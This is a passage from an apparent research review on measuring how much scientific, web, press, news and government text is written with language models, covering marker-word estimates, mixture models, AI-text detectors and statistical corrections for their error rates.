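Lee ran this test on Korean-language abstracts from a collection of 398,296 in the Korea Citation Index, a national index of journals. When Lee forecast 2022 from 2017 and 2018 alone, the largest error for any single style word was 6.3 percentage points, for a very common word whose use had drifted a little. Counting only words that reached at least 1.5 times their expected frequency cut the largest error to 2.2 points. For sets of words, the error ranged from −0.8 to 2.9 points. The gap for such sets was 7.8 points in 2024,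 20.6 in 2025 and 33.0 in the first eight months of 2026. In those eight months, the Korean verb for "suggest" appeared in 21.4 percent of abstracts instead of the expected 5.3 percent. Drift in ordinary Korean can hardly account for a rise of that size.

Lee also built two Korean versions of Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator. In one, Lee picked the best word set on half of the journals and measured β on the other half. In the other, Lee used the same journals for both steps.

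| Year | Simple gap for a set of words | Estimate of β, set picked on other journals | Estimate of β, set picked on the same journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.8 points | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 2025 | 20.6 points | 41.9% | 48.6% |
| 2026 (January to August) | 33.0 points | 72.1% | 81.1% |

The last column is higher because chance has probably pushed up the highest of several noisy results. Holzwarth and colleagues also choose the set using the data they measure, but their sample is much larger, so this should inflate their figures less.

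Lee tested this estimator on the years before ChatGPT, loosening the word-selection rules enough that every test had a set of words to use. The estimates ranged from −1.4 to 7.1 percent. The 2024 estimate of 9.3 percent is too close to that range to mean much, and Lee does not treat it as a measure of LLM use. The 2025 and 2026 estimates are far above the range. However, the test extends the trend line by at most three years, and the 2026 estimate extends it by four.

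### Whether people have picked up the words themselves

Even a perfect forecast would not show whether a person or an LLM wrote the extra words. Lee cites work by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words such as "delve" rose abruptly in podcasts and academic talks after ChatGPT's release. If scientists pick up such words and then write a paper without an LLM, the method still counts it as LLM-assisted. This is a serious error when counting independent sources, because scientists can adopt a chatbot's vocabulary without adopting its opinions.

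Authors may also avoid words that give them away. In a later study, Geng and Trotta found that "delve" became rarer after people began to discuss it as a sign of ChatGPT, while less famous marker words kept becoming more common. A Claude agent wrote all of the English in Lee's own paper, yet the paper uses none of 33 well-known marker words except to discuss them.

Holzwarth and colleagues do not know which of these effects is stronger, but believe both are smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Several findings support this view. If people picked up words one at a time, the words should spread fairly separately, but they now tend to appear together. Kousha and Thelwall, whose results appear in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT* (2025), found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" across papers rose from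 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024.

Plain words are also less common in the texts that contain the rising ones. In 2026, 7.3 percent of the Korean abstracts with at least one of five rising words also contained a plain verb meaning "take a look at", compared with 12.7 percent of the other abstracts. In 2019 the two groups barely differed. A model rewriting whole abstracts would be expected to produce this pattern, but Lee notes that an author who had adopted the entire style would produce it too.

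The timing is harder to explain by imitation. An OpenAI model from 2024 used the Korean verb for "contribute" in 77 percent of the abstracts it drafted for Lee, while two of the company's 2026 models used it in 5 and 6 percent. The share of published abstracts containing the verb fell from 11.9 percent in 2025 to 7.8 percent in 2026. People who had adopted the word themselves would have had little reason to drop it when a new model came out. Lee is more cautious, because a word chosen for its peak in one year tends to become less common the next year anyway.

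Articles that disclose AI writing assistance provide more direct evidence. *Lexical Diffusion*, a study of a single ophthalmology journal, compared these with articles that did not disclose any. The articles with disclosures had a higher density of marker words in their discussion sections, but the study detected no difference in ordinary academic words.

The Korean word for "structural" appeared in 2.4 percent of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1 percent in 2026, but none of the five models that Lee tested used it in more than 6 percent of its abstracts, whatever instructions it was given. The increase may come from tools that Lee did not test, or from a change in how Koreans write. If language models did not cause this increase, they may not have caused some of the smaller increases in other words either.

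### How many texts an extra word stands for

Topaz and Bahl raised a more basic objection in a 2026 letter to *PNAS*. According to Lee's summary, they argued that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common LLM use is, and that researchers should not use it to explain who uses models and why. To estimate the number of assisted texts from the extra words, researchers need to know how often assisted texts contain marker words, which depends on what people ask the model to do.

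Lee's experiments show how much it depends on this. For a set of 47 Korean marker words, p was 27.0 percent in 2026 and the gap was 33.0 points. Lee had several models produce abstracts and measured r, the share that contained at least one of the words. When OpenAI's model drafted abstracts from titles alone, r was 68 percent, so

β = 0.33 / (0.68 − 0.27) = 0.81

The other two models that drafted abstracts of similar length gave 77 and 97 percent. When models rewrote an existing abstract, r was only 40 to 48 percent, and β would have to exceed 100 percent to explain the gap. When they only polished it, r was 26 to 35 percent, hardly different from human text. The Korean abstracts of 2026 therefore cannot all have been polished in the way Lee's experiment tested. Some authors must have relied on models more heavily, or used models or prompts that produce these words more often. But β remains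 unknown because we don't know the mixture of drafting, rewriting and polishing.

Lee accepts the objection and gives the 33 percent as the main result. This minimum needs no value for r, but it assumes that people did not produce the extra words on their own. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the calibration by choosing a set of words so broad that they can treat r as 1. This is reasonable for text that a model has drafted or thoroughly revised. But the estimate can miss a light edit that adds no marker words, just as the mixture model largely missed proofreading.

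The second half of the objection applies to the comparison between countries. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use models as often as others but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words. If they are right, part of the difference between 28 percent in the United Kingdom and 85 percent in South Korea reflects how authors edit a model's suggestions rather than how often they use one.

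## Counting documents with AI-text detectors

The mixture model and the marker-word method each give one figure for a whole corpus. A detector scores documents one at a time, so researchers can compare the documents it flags with the rest, as Gusev did with pairs of peer reviews. They can also count the flagged documents to estimate prevalence, but detectors misclassify some documents, so the raw count can be too high or too low.

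### From paired texts to a score

To train their detector, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, paired passages from scientific papers written before 2021 with rewrites by four open models. The rewrites kept the topic, the equations and roughly the length, because the original and rewritten sets have to match, as the mixture model's reference samples do. Public datasets brought the total to about ten million examples, with text from 78 models in seven families, such as GPT and Llama.

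The MELD detector maps each word or word fragment, in its context, to a point in a 48-dimensional space. Training places eight reference points for human writing in this space and one for each model family. A word scores high if it lies closer to a family's point than to the nearest human point. A document's score is the average of its highest-scoring quarter of words, so a few model-written paragraphs can raise the score of a long text written mostly by a person.

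To turn the score into a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold. Li and colleagues run the detector on text known to be human and set the threshold at, for example, the score that only 1 percent of that text exceeds. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more model-written ones. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that users decide how many false accusations they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match.

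Pangram, a commercial detector that researchers often use, divides a document into windows, classifies each one and reports what fraction of the document is AI-generated (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*). Its developers, Emi and Spero, concentrated its training on hard examples because most documents are easy to classify (2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). Other detectors, such as Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model and need no labelled examples.

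### A document's score and a corpus's share

On some detectors' scales, the score measures how heavily a model edited the text. A score of 0.3 does not mean that a model wrote 30 percent of the document, or that there is a 30 percent chance that a model wrote it. *MixDetect* (2026) points out that even on these editing scales, two documents can have the same overall score when a model rewrote one paragraph of the first and lightly touched up all of the second.

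As with the mixture model, the average AI fraction of a corpus does not determine how many documents contain model-written text. If an agency has ten equally long reports, the average is 10 percent whether a model wrote one whole report or a tenth of each, but the share of reports with any model-written text is 10 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

The risk of wrongly flagging a human-written paper also depends on its length. If a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of windows and its errors are independent, a human-written paper with 20 windows has a 46 percent chance of at least one false flag, but almost no chance of false flags on more than half of its windows. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) warn in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that the errors may not be independent, because an author whose style resembles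 a model's could trigger false flags in many windows of the same paper. They were discussing a NeurIPS 2026 track that rejected 178 submissions after Pangram had flagged a large share of their windows.

### Correcting the count

Two error rates connect the number of flags to the true share. Sensitivity is the share of LLM-assisted documents that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human documents that it flags. The correction works like the mixture model's calculation for a single word, with flags in place of the word. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

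true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5 percent of a corpus, with a false positive rate of 2 percent and a sensitivity of 80 percent. The true share is then

(0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.038

or about 3.8 percent. In 1,000 documents, about 38 are LLM-assisted and the detector catches 31 of them. It also flags 19 of the 962 human documents. The correction repairs the total, but it cannot identify which 19 of the 50 flags are wrong.

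False positives matter most when use is rare, because nearly every document is then a chance to make one. When use is common, sensitivity matters more:

| False positive rate | Sensitivity | True share if 5% are flagged | True share if 40% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5.1% | 49% |
| 2% | 80% | 3.8% | 49% |
| 4% | 80% | 1.3% | 47% |
| 2% | 60% | 5.2% | 66% |
| 2% | 95% | 3.2% | 41% |

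When a detector flags 5 percent of documents, raising the false positive rate from 1 to 4 percent cuts the estimated share of AI-written documents by three quarters, but the same change hardly affects the estimate when the detector flags 40 percent.

The error rates are themselves estimates. In their study of AI reviewers for *Nature* journals, Kim and colleagues used this correction to count pairs of criticisms that made the same point. Their false positive rate rested on 3 errors in 94 test pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 9 percent. They therefore recalculated the result 10,000 times, varying both the error rates and the sample of papers. When the flagged share fell below the false positive rate, the formula gave a negative number, which they set to zero.

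### How accurate detectors are, and on what

On text that is either fully human or fully model-written, the best detectors now make few mistakes. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from news and novels to résumés and restaurant reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each. With the threshold at 0.5, the results were:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Model passages missed, depending on the model |
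|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa detects nearly all AI-generated text only because it flags almost every document. Its sensitivity and false positive rate are therefore nearly equal. The correction divides by the difference between them, which is close to zero, so RoBERTa's flags are of little use for estimating the true share of AI-generated documents.

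The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, though their actual false positive rates could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. All three detectors caught nearly all the text that models wrote from a simple request, but they missed 10 to 18 percent of passages in which a model imitated a particular author, and 24 to 29 percent of the scientific passages in that group. Rewriting a model's text to disguise it also makes it harder to detect.

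These rates do not apply to other kinds of document. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of Open Pangram, a free version of the detector, so that it flagged 1 percent of the human text in a standard test set. On web pages from before 2022, which predate ChatGPT, the same threshold flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. These false flags were concentrated on certain sites, probably because page templates triggered the detector.

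Detector accuracy also depends on the length and format of the text. Li and colleagues found that a threshold meant to flag 1 percent of human texts flagged 5.5 percent of those with at most 192 words. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4, a recent version of a commercial detector, caught only 32 percent of model-written mathematical proofs when given text extracted from PDF files.

Researchers can measure a detector's false positives on old documents of the kind they are studying, as *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did with application essays from before ChatGPT. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody knows which recent essays had help from a model, so researchers borrow a figure from test sets. That figure is too high if the detector trained on similar text. When Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts from the collection used to train Open Pangram,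 its sensitivity fell from 90 to 73 percent. Estimates corrected for these errors are therefore usually more trustworthy when AI use is near zero than when it is high.

### What "AI-generated" means when a model polished the text

Accuracy tests that use only human-written and model-written text leave out the drafts that many people write themselves and then have a model improve. Gusev's critique study flagged any review that scored higher than 99.9 percent of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. Gusev reports that at this threshold the detector MELD flagged all of 5,000 model-written reviews and at most 0.4 percent of the pre-2023 reviews from any one conference or journal. It also flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that GPT-6 Luna had only polished.

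MELD detects polished text much less often than generated text, so the share it flags can have more than one interpretation. If it flags 32 percent of a set of reviews, a model could have written 32 percent of them and polished none, or polished 81 percent and written none. The correction formula can't resolve this because it requires a single sensitivity for all assisted text.

Saha and colleagues tested how detectors handle the range between these extremes. They took 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had several models polish them, expand their main points into new reviews, or review the same papers from scratch. Pangram and GPTZero can each return "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". On the harder part of the test, with newer models and more varied prompts, they labelled these shares "AI":

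| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Many conferences let reviewers use a model to polish their reviews but not to write them. Saha and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently enforce such a rule. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews, so a 3 percent error rate would mean about 2,250 false accusations if every reviewer had written their own draft and polished it with a model. The "Mixed" label doesn't solve the problem, because detectors use it differently. Pangram labeled 75 percent of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero labeled only 10.5 percent "Human" and most of the others "Mixed".

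Polishing can also change a review's content. Models sometimes added new criticisms when they were given the paper, a high word limit or no instruction to preserve the content. Pangram labelled around 20 percent of the reviews from such requests "AI". A reviewer who asks only for better English may therefore get back a review with criticisms that came from the model.

These results affect how to interpret the claim, based on Pangram's labels, that AI generated 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews. Saha and colleagues argue that the figure probably includes many reviews of mixed authorship. Even if all the remaining reviewers had used a model to carefully polish their drafts, an error rate of 3.1 percent would produce only about 2.5 of the 21 points. Reviews that a model expanded from a person's notes could account for far more, since Pangram labels over nine in ten of them "AI". The 21 percent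 is therefore reasonable evidence of how often a model wrote most of the sentences but, like the mixture estimates, weak evidence of how often it supplied the judgement.

Some detectors try to identify what kind of help a writer got from AI. Li and colleagues applied MELD to sections of arXiv papers, with a threshold that flagged 1 percent of sections from 2016 to 2022. The flagged share rose from 4.1 percent in 2023 to 25.4 percent in the first seven months of 2026. MELD classed most of the flagged sections as polished or paraphrased and fewer than 2 percent as written from scratch. That fits the evidence that people mostly ask chatbots to rework existing text, but nobody can check the classification against how the authors used AI.

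### One in ten web pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) used the detector Open Pangram to score 490,000 English-language web pages. The pages came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. Pew took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026 and counted those that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 on this detector as a sign of AI editing, so Pew's count includes pages that a model probably only edited.

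Pew Research Center flagged 10 percent of the pages in the July 2026 sample. Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, so Pew also looked at pages dated after ChatGPT's release and flagged 35 percent of them. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset, so the 35 percent figure may not hold for new pages in general.

Open Pangram also flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be errors. If its sensitivity is about 73 percent, as Visokay and colleagues estimated with a different threshold, the corrected share for July 2026 is

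(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.73 − 0.01) = 0.125

or 12.5 percent. At this level of use, the missed pages outnumber the false flags.

False flags matter much more on government and university sites, where Pew flagged only about 1 percent of pages in its 2026 samples, compared with around 10 percent of .com pages. For .gov, that is about five of 669 pages. Pew flagged roughly 0.3 percent of .gov pages in 2021 and 2022, so two of the five are probably errors. The remaining three are too few to show that government sites had begun to use models.

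To check the detector, Pew Research Center ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram 3.3, the company's commercial version. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them. However, both call most pages human, so they would often agree even if they picked pages to flag at random. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they actually reach:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

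Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pew's kappa was only 0.61, which implies a chance agreement of about 90 percent. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, each would flag about 54 in 1,000, but they would have only 34 of those pages in common. When one detector flagged a page, the other would flag it too just 63 percent of the time. The totals can still match because each detector's extra flags offset the other's. The check therefore supports Pew's percentages much better than it supports a verdict on any single page.

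Matching totals from two detectors are only modest confirmation when the same company made both. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 missed 36 percent of the model-written texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their estimate of web use because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They combine Open Pangram with Binoculars and correct for the errors of both. Their estimate is more than three times Pew's 10 percent, and the correction explains little of the difference, since it raises Pew's figure only to about 12.5 percent. They also removed menus and other boilerplate and skipped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew scored the whole body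 text of each page. These choices and the different thresholds probably account for most of the gap.

The two studies agree on where model-written text is most common. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share across all languages at 29.5 percent for .com, 14.6 percent for .org, and about 6 percent for .edu and .gov. Their estimate for .gov was 1.8 percent in December 2021, when the true share was presumably close to zero, so the rise of 4.0 points since then is more reliable than the current estimate itself.

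### A detector and the mixture model on the same papers

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in model-written ones. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) tested this claim in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* by applying Pangram and the mixture model to the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers.

They began with computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of them, but the mixture model gave 13.1 percent for review papers and 1.9 percent for other papers. Uncorrected, it would have shown an 11-point gap between the two groups before ChatGPT existed. Elazar and Antoniak removed this error with the Rogan–Gladen formula, using a separate false positive rate for each group and assuming that the method misses nothing. The estimates for computer science were:

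| Type of paper | Mixture model, 2023 | Mixture model, 2025 | Pangram, 2023 | Pangram, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review papers | 12.9% | 28.2% | 7.4% | 43.3% |
| Other papers | 6.2% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both methods show more model-written text in review papers than in other papers, and a steep rise in both groups. The mixture estimates doubled or tripled in two years, but Pangram's grew about sixfold for review papers and almost ninefold for the others.

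Part of the disagreement may come from what each method counts, since an abstract that is half model-written can count fully in Pangram's total but only as half in the mixture model's. The mixture model's reference sample may also be out of date, which would lower its 2025 figures. Sampling error also contributes, because Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on only 100 papers a month to save money. Only about 100 of the papers sampled in 2025 were review papers, so the 43.3 percent has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

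Review papers are more likely to be model-written than other papers, but they made up only about 8 percent of computer science papers in 2025. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that model-written papers of other kinds outnumbered model-written reviews by almost six to one.

An abstract is also an imperfect guide to the rest of a paper. Pangram flagged the full text of only 57.9 percent of the papers whose abstracts it had flagged. The 2025 shares fall to 26 percent for review papers and 16 percent for others when judged by full text. These figures are probably too low, because Elazar and Antoniak did not check the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues' biomedical estimates were higher for full papers than for abstracts, because traces of model use anywhere in a paper were enough to count it. Pangram instead classifies a text by how much of it looks model-written,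 so a long human-written body can outweigh a model-written abstract.

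## How much press releases, news and government documents rely on language models

Researchers have used the mixture model and detectors to estimate how much of the text from companies, newspapers and government agencies is LLM-assisted. Their estimates range from zero to almost half, partly because the institutions differ and because some researchers counted sentences while others counted documents.

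### Four kinds of text up to 2024

In *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture model to 537,413 corporate press releases, 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams, 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 304.3 million LinkedIn job postings. The texts go back to January 2022, when the true share of text written with language models was close to zero, so the estimates for the earliest texts show roughly how much the method overestimates. Those estimates were 1.5 percent for complaints, 2 to 3 percent for corporate releases and 0 to 2 percent for job postings at small firms.

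The estimates began to climb a few months after ChatGPT came out. For complaints, they reached 15.3 percent in August 2023 and 17.7 percent a year later. For corporate releases, they varied by distribution service. On Newswire, the estimate was 24.3 percent in December 2023 and 23.8 percent in September 2024. On PR Newswire, which serves more large corporations, it was 16.4 percent and 16.5 percent in the same months. The estimate for UN releases rose from 3.1 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 10.1 percent in the third, and to 13.7 percent a year after that.

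These figures are all shares of sentences, although Liang and colleagues write in their summary that roughly 24 percent of corporate press releases involve LLM-assisted writing, which sounds like a share of documents.

The figure for job postings is the least representative of the four. Across all postings, the estimate was 3 to 4 percent. The "nearly 10 percent" in the summary applies to small firms, defined in most of the analysis as those that advertised no more than two vacancies a year. Among small firms, the estimate was 14.1 percent for those founded after 2015 and 4.0 percent for those founded before 1980. The summary also dates the figure to late 2024, although the LinkedIn data end in October 2023.

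The estimates for complaints from January to August 2024 vary widely by state, from 29.2 percent in Arkansas to 17.4 percent in California and 2.6 percent in West Virginia. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extremes may partly be noise, since small states have fewer complaints. But Arkansas had 7,376, and if each had been written separately, chance could hardly explain the 12-point gap with California. If many people used the same template, however, there would be far fewer separately written texts, and one popular template could shift a whole state's figure.

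### Whether the growth stopped

Liang and colleagues found that the rapid growth slowed or stopped in all four kinds of text from mid to late 2023. They acknowledged that people might have become better at using the tools, or that newer models might write in ways that are harder to tell from human prose. An ageing reference sample would also hide continued growth. The UN series kept growing, by about a third in its last year.

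*Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written* (Aerts, 2026) reports a newer count for PR Newswire by Pangram Labs, the company behind the Pangram detector. Pangram scanned 178,672 English-language releases from a 12-month period and found some AI-generated text in 34 percent of them. The weekly share rose from 22 percent in August 2025 to a peak of 48 percent in June 2026. Pangram flags human text so rarely that false positives are unlikely to explain the increase.

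To compare these figures with the earlier 16.5 percent, one has to convert releases into text. According to Aerts, 25 percent of the flagged releases were fully AI-generated, and the median flagged release was 52 percent AI-written. So a quarter of the flagged releases were at 100 percent, another quarter were somewhere between 52 and 100, and the remaining half were between 0 and 52. The average for a flagged release must therefore lie between these limits:

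lowest: 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 52 + 0.5 × 0 = 38 percent

highest: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 52 = 76 percent

Since Pangram flagged 34 percent of all releases, AI-generated text made up between 13 and 26 percent of the average release that year. The estimate of 16.5 percent from September 2024 falls inside this range, so the yearly average alone doesn't show growth. For the June peak, the range is 18 to 36 percent, if flagged releases had the same mix of light and heavy use then as in the rest of the year.

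The growth since 2024 may be larger than this comparison suggests. Pangram also scanned the PR Newswire releases that Liang and colleagues had studied, and Aerts concludes that the earlier estimates were too high. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion is still plausible, because the mixture model also gave higher figures than Pangram for computer science abstracts from 2023.

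Surveys of the people who write press releases do show a plateau. Muck Rack (2026), which sells public relations software, reported in January that 76 percent of public relations professionals used generative AI, almost the same as a year earlier. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) drew on a survey of nearly 1,000 communications professionals. These results are compatible with a doubling in AI-assisted releases, because someone who uses a chatbot for one release a year counts as a user just as much as someone who uses it for all of them. Muck Rack also found that the share of professionals with at least one paid AI tool rose from 57 to 75 percent in a year, which suggests heavier use.

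Heavy use is concentrated in certain industries and distribution services. Aerts found AI text in 64 percent of releases about advertising, 44 percent of those from financial technology firms and 25 percent of those about banking and financial services. PRWeb and Newswire.com, two cheaper services that serve smaller businesses, had nearly double PR Newswire's rate.

One marketing company, HelloNation, issued 2,265 of the releases on behalf of local businesses. Pangram classed 2,198 of them as fully AI-generated, about one in seven of all the fully AI-generated releases in the sample. HelloNation presumably used the same tools for all of them, though a reader might think they came from many separate businesses. But HelloNation issued only 1.3 percent of the releases Pangram scanned, so it probably explains little of the overall increase.

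### American newspapers

The largest count for newspapers is in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which used Pangram to classify 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as mixed, for a total of 9.1 percent.

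Small papers account for most of the flagged articles. Pangram flagged 1.7 percent of articles at papers with a print circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3 percent at smaller ones. Rates also varied by owner, with two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, above 15 percent and the papers of Hearst and Nash Holdings below 1 percent. At Advance Publications, Pangram flagged 81 percent of the weather reports. A weather report based on official data may lose little if a model writes it, so the rates for health (11.7 percent) and for crime and justice (5.2 percent) are more relevant to how far newspapers are independent sources.

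Pangram also flagged 31.0 percent of articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, compared with 8.0 percent of English articles. To test whether machine translation could trigger the detector, Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations got lower AI scores than the originals on average, so translation by GPT-4.1 doesn't explain the gap, though newsrooms may use other tools.

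They also ran a second detector, GPTZero, on 500 articles that Pangram had flagged and 500 that it had not. GPTZero agreed on 78.4 percent of the first group and 98.4 percent of the second. If those rates hold for the full collection, GPTZero would flag this share of all articles:

0.784 × 9.1 + 0.016 × 90.9 = 8.6 percent

The two totals are almost the same, but about one in six of the articles GPTZero flags would be ones that Pangram labels human-written. As with Pew's web pages, the overall percentage is more reliable than the label on any one article.

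In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined more than 40,000 articles from January 2020 to November 2024. About 16,800 were opinion articles from major, local and college newspapers in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the rest came from local newspapers, television and radio in the United States. They counted an article as AI-generated only if at least two of three detectors (Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero) did, and they excluded articles that GPTZero called mixed. The share they counted as AI-generated grew 10.07-fold at local newspapers and 8.63-fold at college newspapers between 2020–2022 and 2023–2024, and grew less at major newspapers.

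A tenfold increase in the share of flagged articles reveals little about how common AI-generated articles had become. Almost no newspaper article from 2020 to 2022 can have come from ChatGPT, so nearly all the flags from those years must be false positives or automated templates. The ratio therefore divides the later share by the detectors' error rate. A tenfold rise brings the share to 1 percent if the detectors wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the early articles, and to 5 percent if they wrongly flagged 0.5 percent. More accurate detectors would have produced a larger multiple from the same articles. Ansari and colleagues also noticed that some of the flagged broadcast and radio items were weather forecasts and subscription adverts built from templates, which need not involve a language model.

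Their data are more useful for showing where model-written text appears in an article. According to GPTZero's sentence-level scores, the first 40 percent of an AI-flagged opinion article was the most likely to be AI-generated and the last 20 percent the least likely. Ansari and colleagues infer that authors use a model to get started and write the conclusion themselves. If so, the opinion at the end may be the author's own, though the model's framing of the question could still have influenced it.

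### Opinion pages and disclosure

At the country's best-known newspapers, AI text is more common in opinion pieces than in news articles. Russell and colleagues compared the two in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 4.56 percent of the opinion pieces and 0.71 percent of the news articles, a ratio of 6.4. The ratio ranged from about 1.6 at the *New York Times* to 10 at the *Washington Post*.

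False positives can't explain these numbers. In a longer series of 44,803 opinion pieces from the same papers, Pangram flagged only 5 of the 5,029 published before December 2022, or 0.1 percent. By 2025, it was flagging 3.4 percent.

Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged pieces. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while regular columnists stayed below 0.5 percent. Readers value these pieces for the personal judgement of a senator or a Nobel laureate, so they would probably want to know if a chatbot had supplied part of the argument. Pangram's labels don't show this, because 86.5 percent of the flagged opinion pieces were labelled mixed, which could mean that a chatbot smoothed a few paragraphs of the author's own argument or that the author added a personal anecdote to a chatbot's argument.

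Newspapers rarely disclose AI use to readers. Russell and colleagues read 200 articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper in their large sample, and found no disclosure in 193 (96.5 percent). They found no public AI policy at 186 of the papers. Twelve others allowed AI use under stated conditions, and two prohibited it, even though each had published a flagged article.

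The sample can't show how many of all assisted articles go undisclosed, because it includes only articles that Pangram flagged. Some of the 193 articles could also be false positives, with nothing to disclose. If Pangram wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all articles, as it did with old opinion pieces, then about one in ninety flagged articles is a false positive, or about two of the 193.

Undisclosed use matters partly because AI-generated articles may be less accurate. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one fabricated or unsupported claim, such as an invented quote or wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. Part of the gap may be due to the newspapers rather than the model, since a disproportionate share of the flagged articles come from small newspapers, which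 can afford less fact-checking.

### Government documents

Atkinson and O'Bryan chose ten series of public documents from the United States and China and collected up to 100 documents per series for each of the years 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026, a total of 3,068. They ran each document through Pangram and averaged the AI fractions. The averages for 2021 were all zero, except for 1 percent at China's internet regulator. For 2026, they cover documents up to 25 April:

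| Series | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 95% interval for 2026 | Documents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily*, commentary in the Chinese army's newspaper | 1% | 16% | 14% | 9–21% | 100 |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | 2% | 7% | 13% | 7–19% | 100 |
| Chinese science ministry, work briefings | 3% | 4% | 11% | 2–21% | 42 |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 1% | 4% | 10% | 4–17% | 35 |
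| News from DARPA, the US defence research agency | 0% | 4% | 8% | 0–20% | 13 |
| US Federal Register, documents about AI | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0–3% | 86 |
| Chinese State Council, policy documents about AI | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0–2% | 19 |
| Chinese official commentary on AI policies | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0–2% | 100 |
| Chinese ministries, documents about AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–1% | 65 |
| White House science office, news | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–0% | 5 |

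Only the first four series show a statistically significant sign of AI writing in 2026, meaning that the 95 percent interval excludes zero. The average across series was 7 percent for China (interval 2 to 12 percent) and 5 percent for the United States (1 to 11 percent). These intervals overlap too much to tell which country's average is higher.

The estimates of zero are less informative than they look. The interval for the White House science office comes from repeatedly resampling the same five documents, all of which scored zero, so every resample also averages zero. If 30 percent of the office's releases contained AI text, five chosen at random would still all be free of it about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

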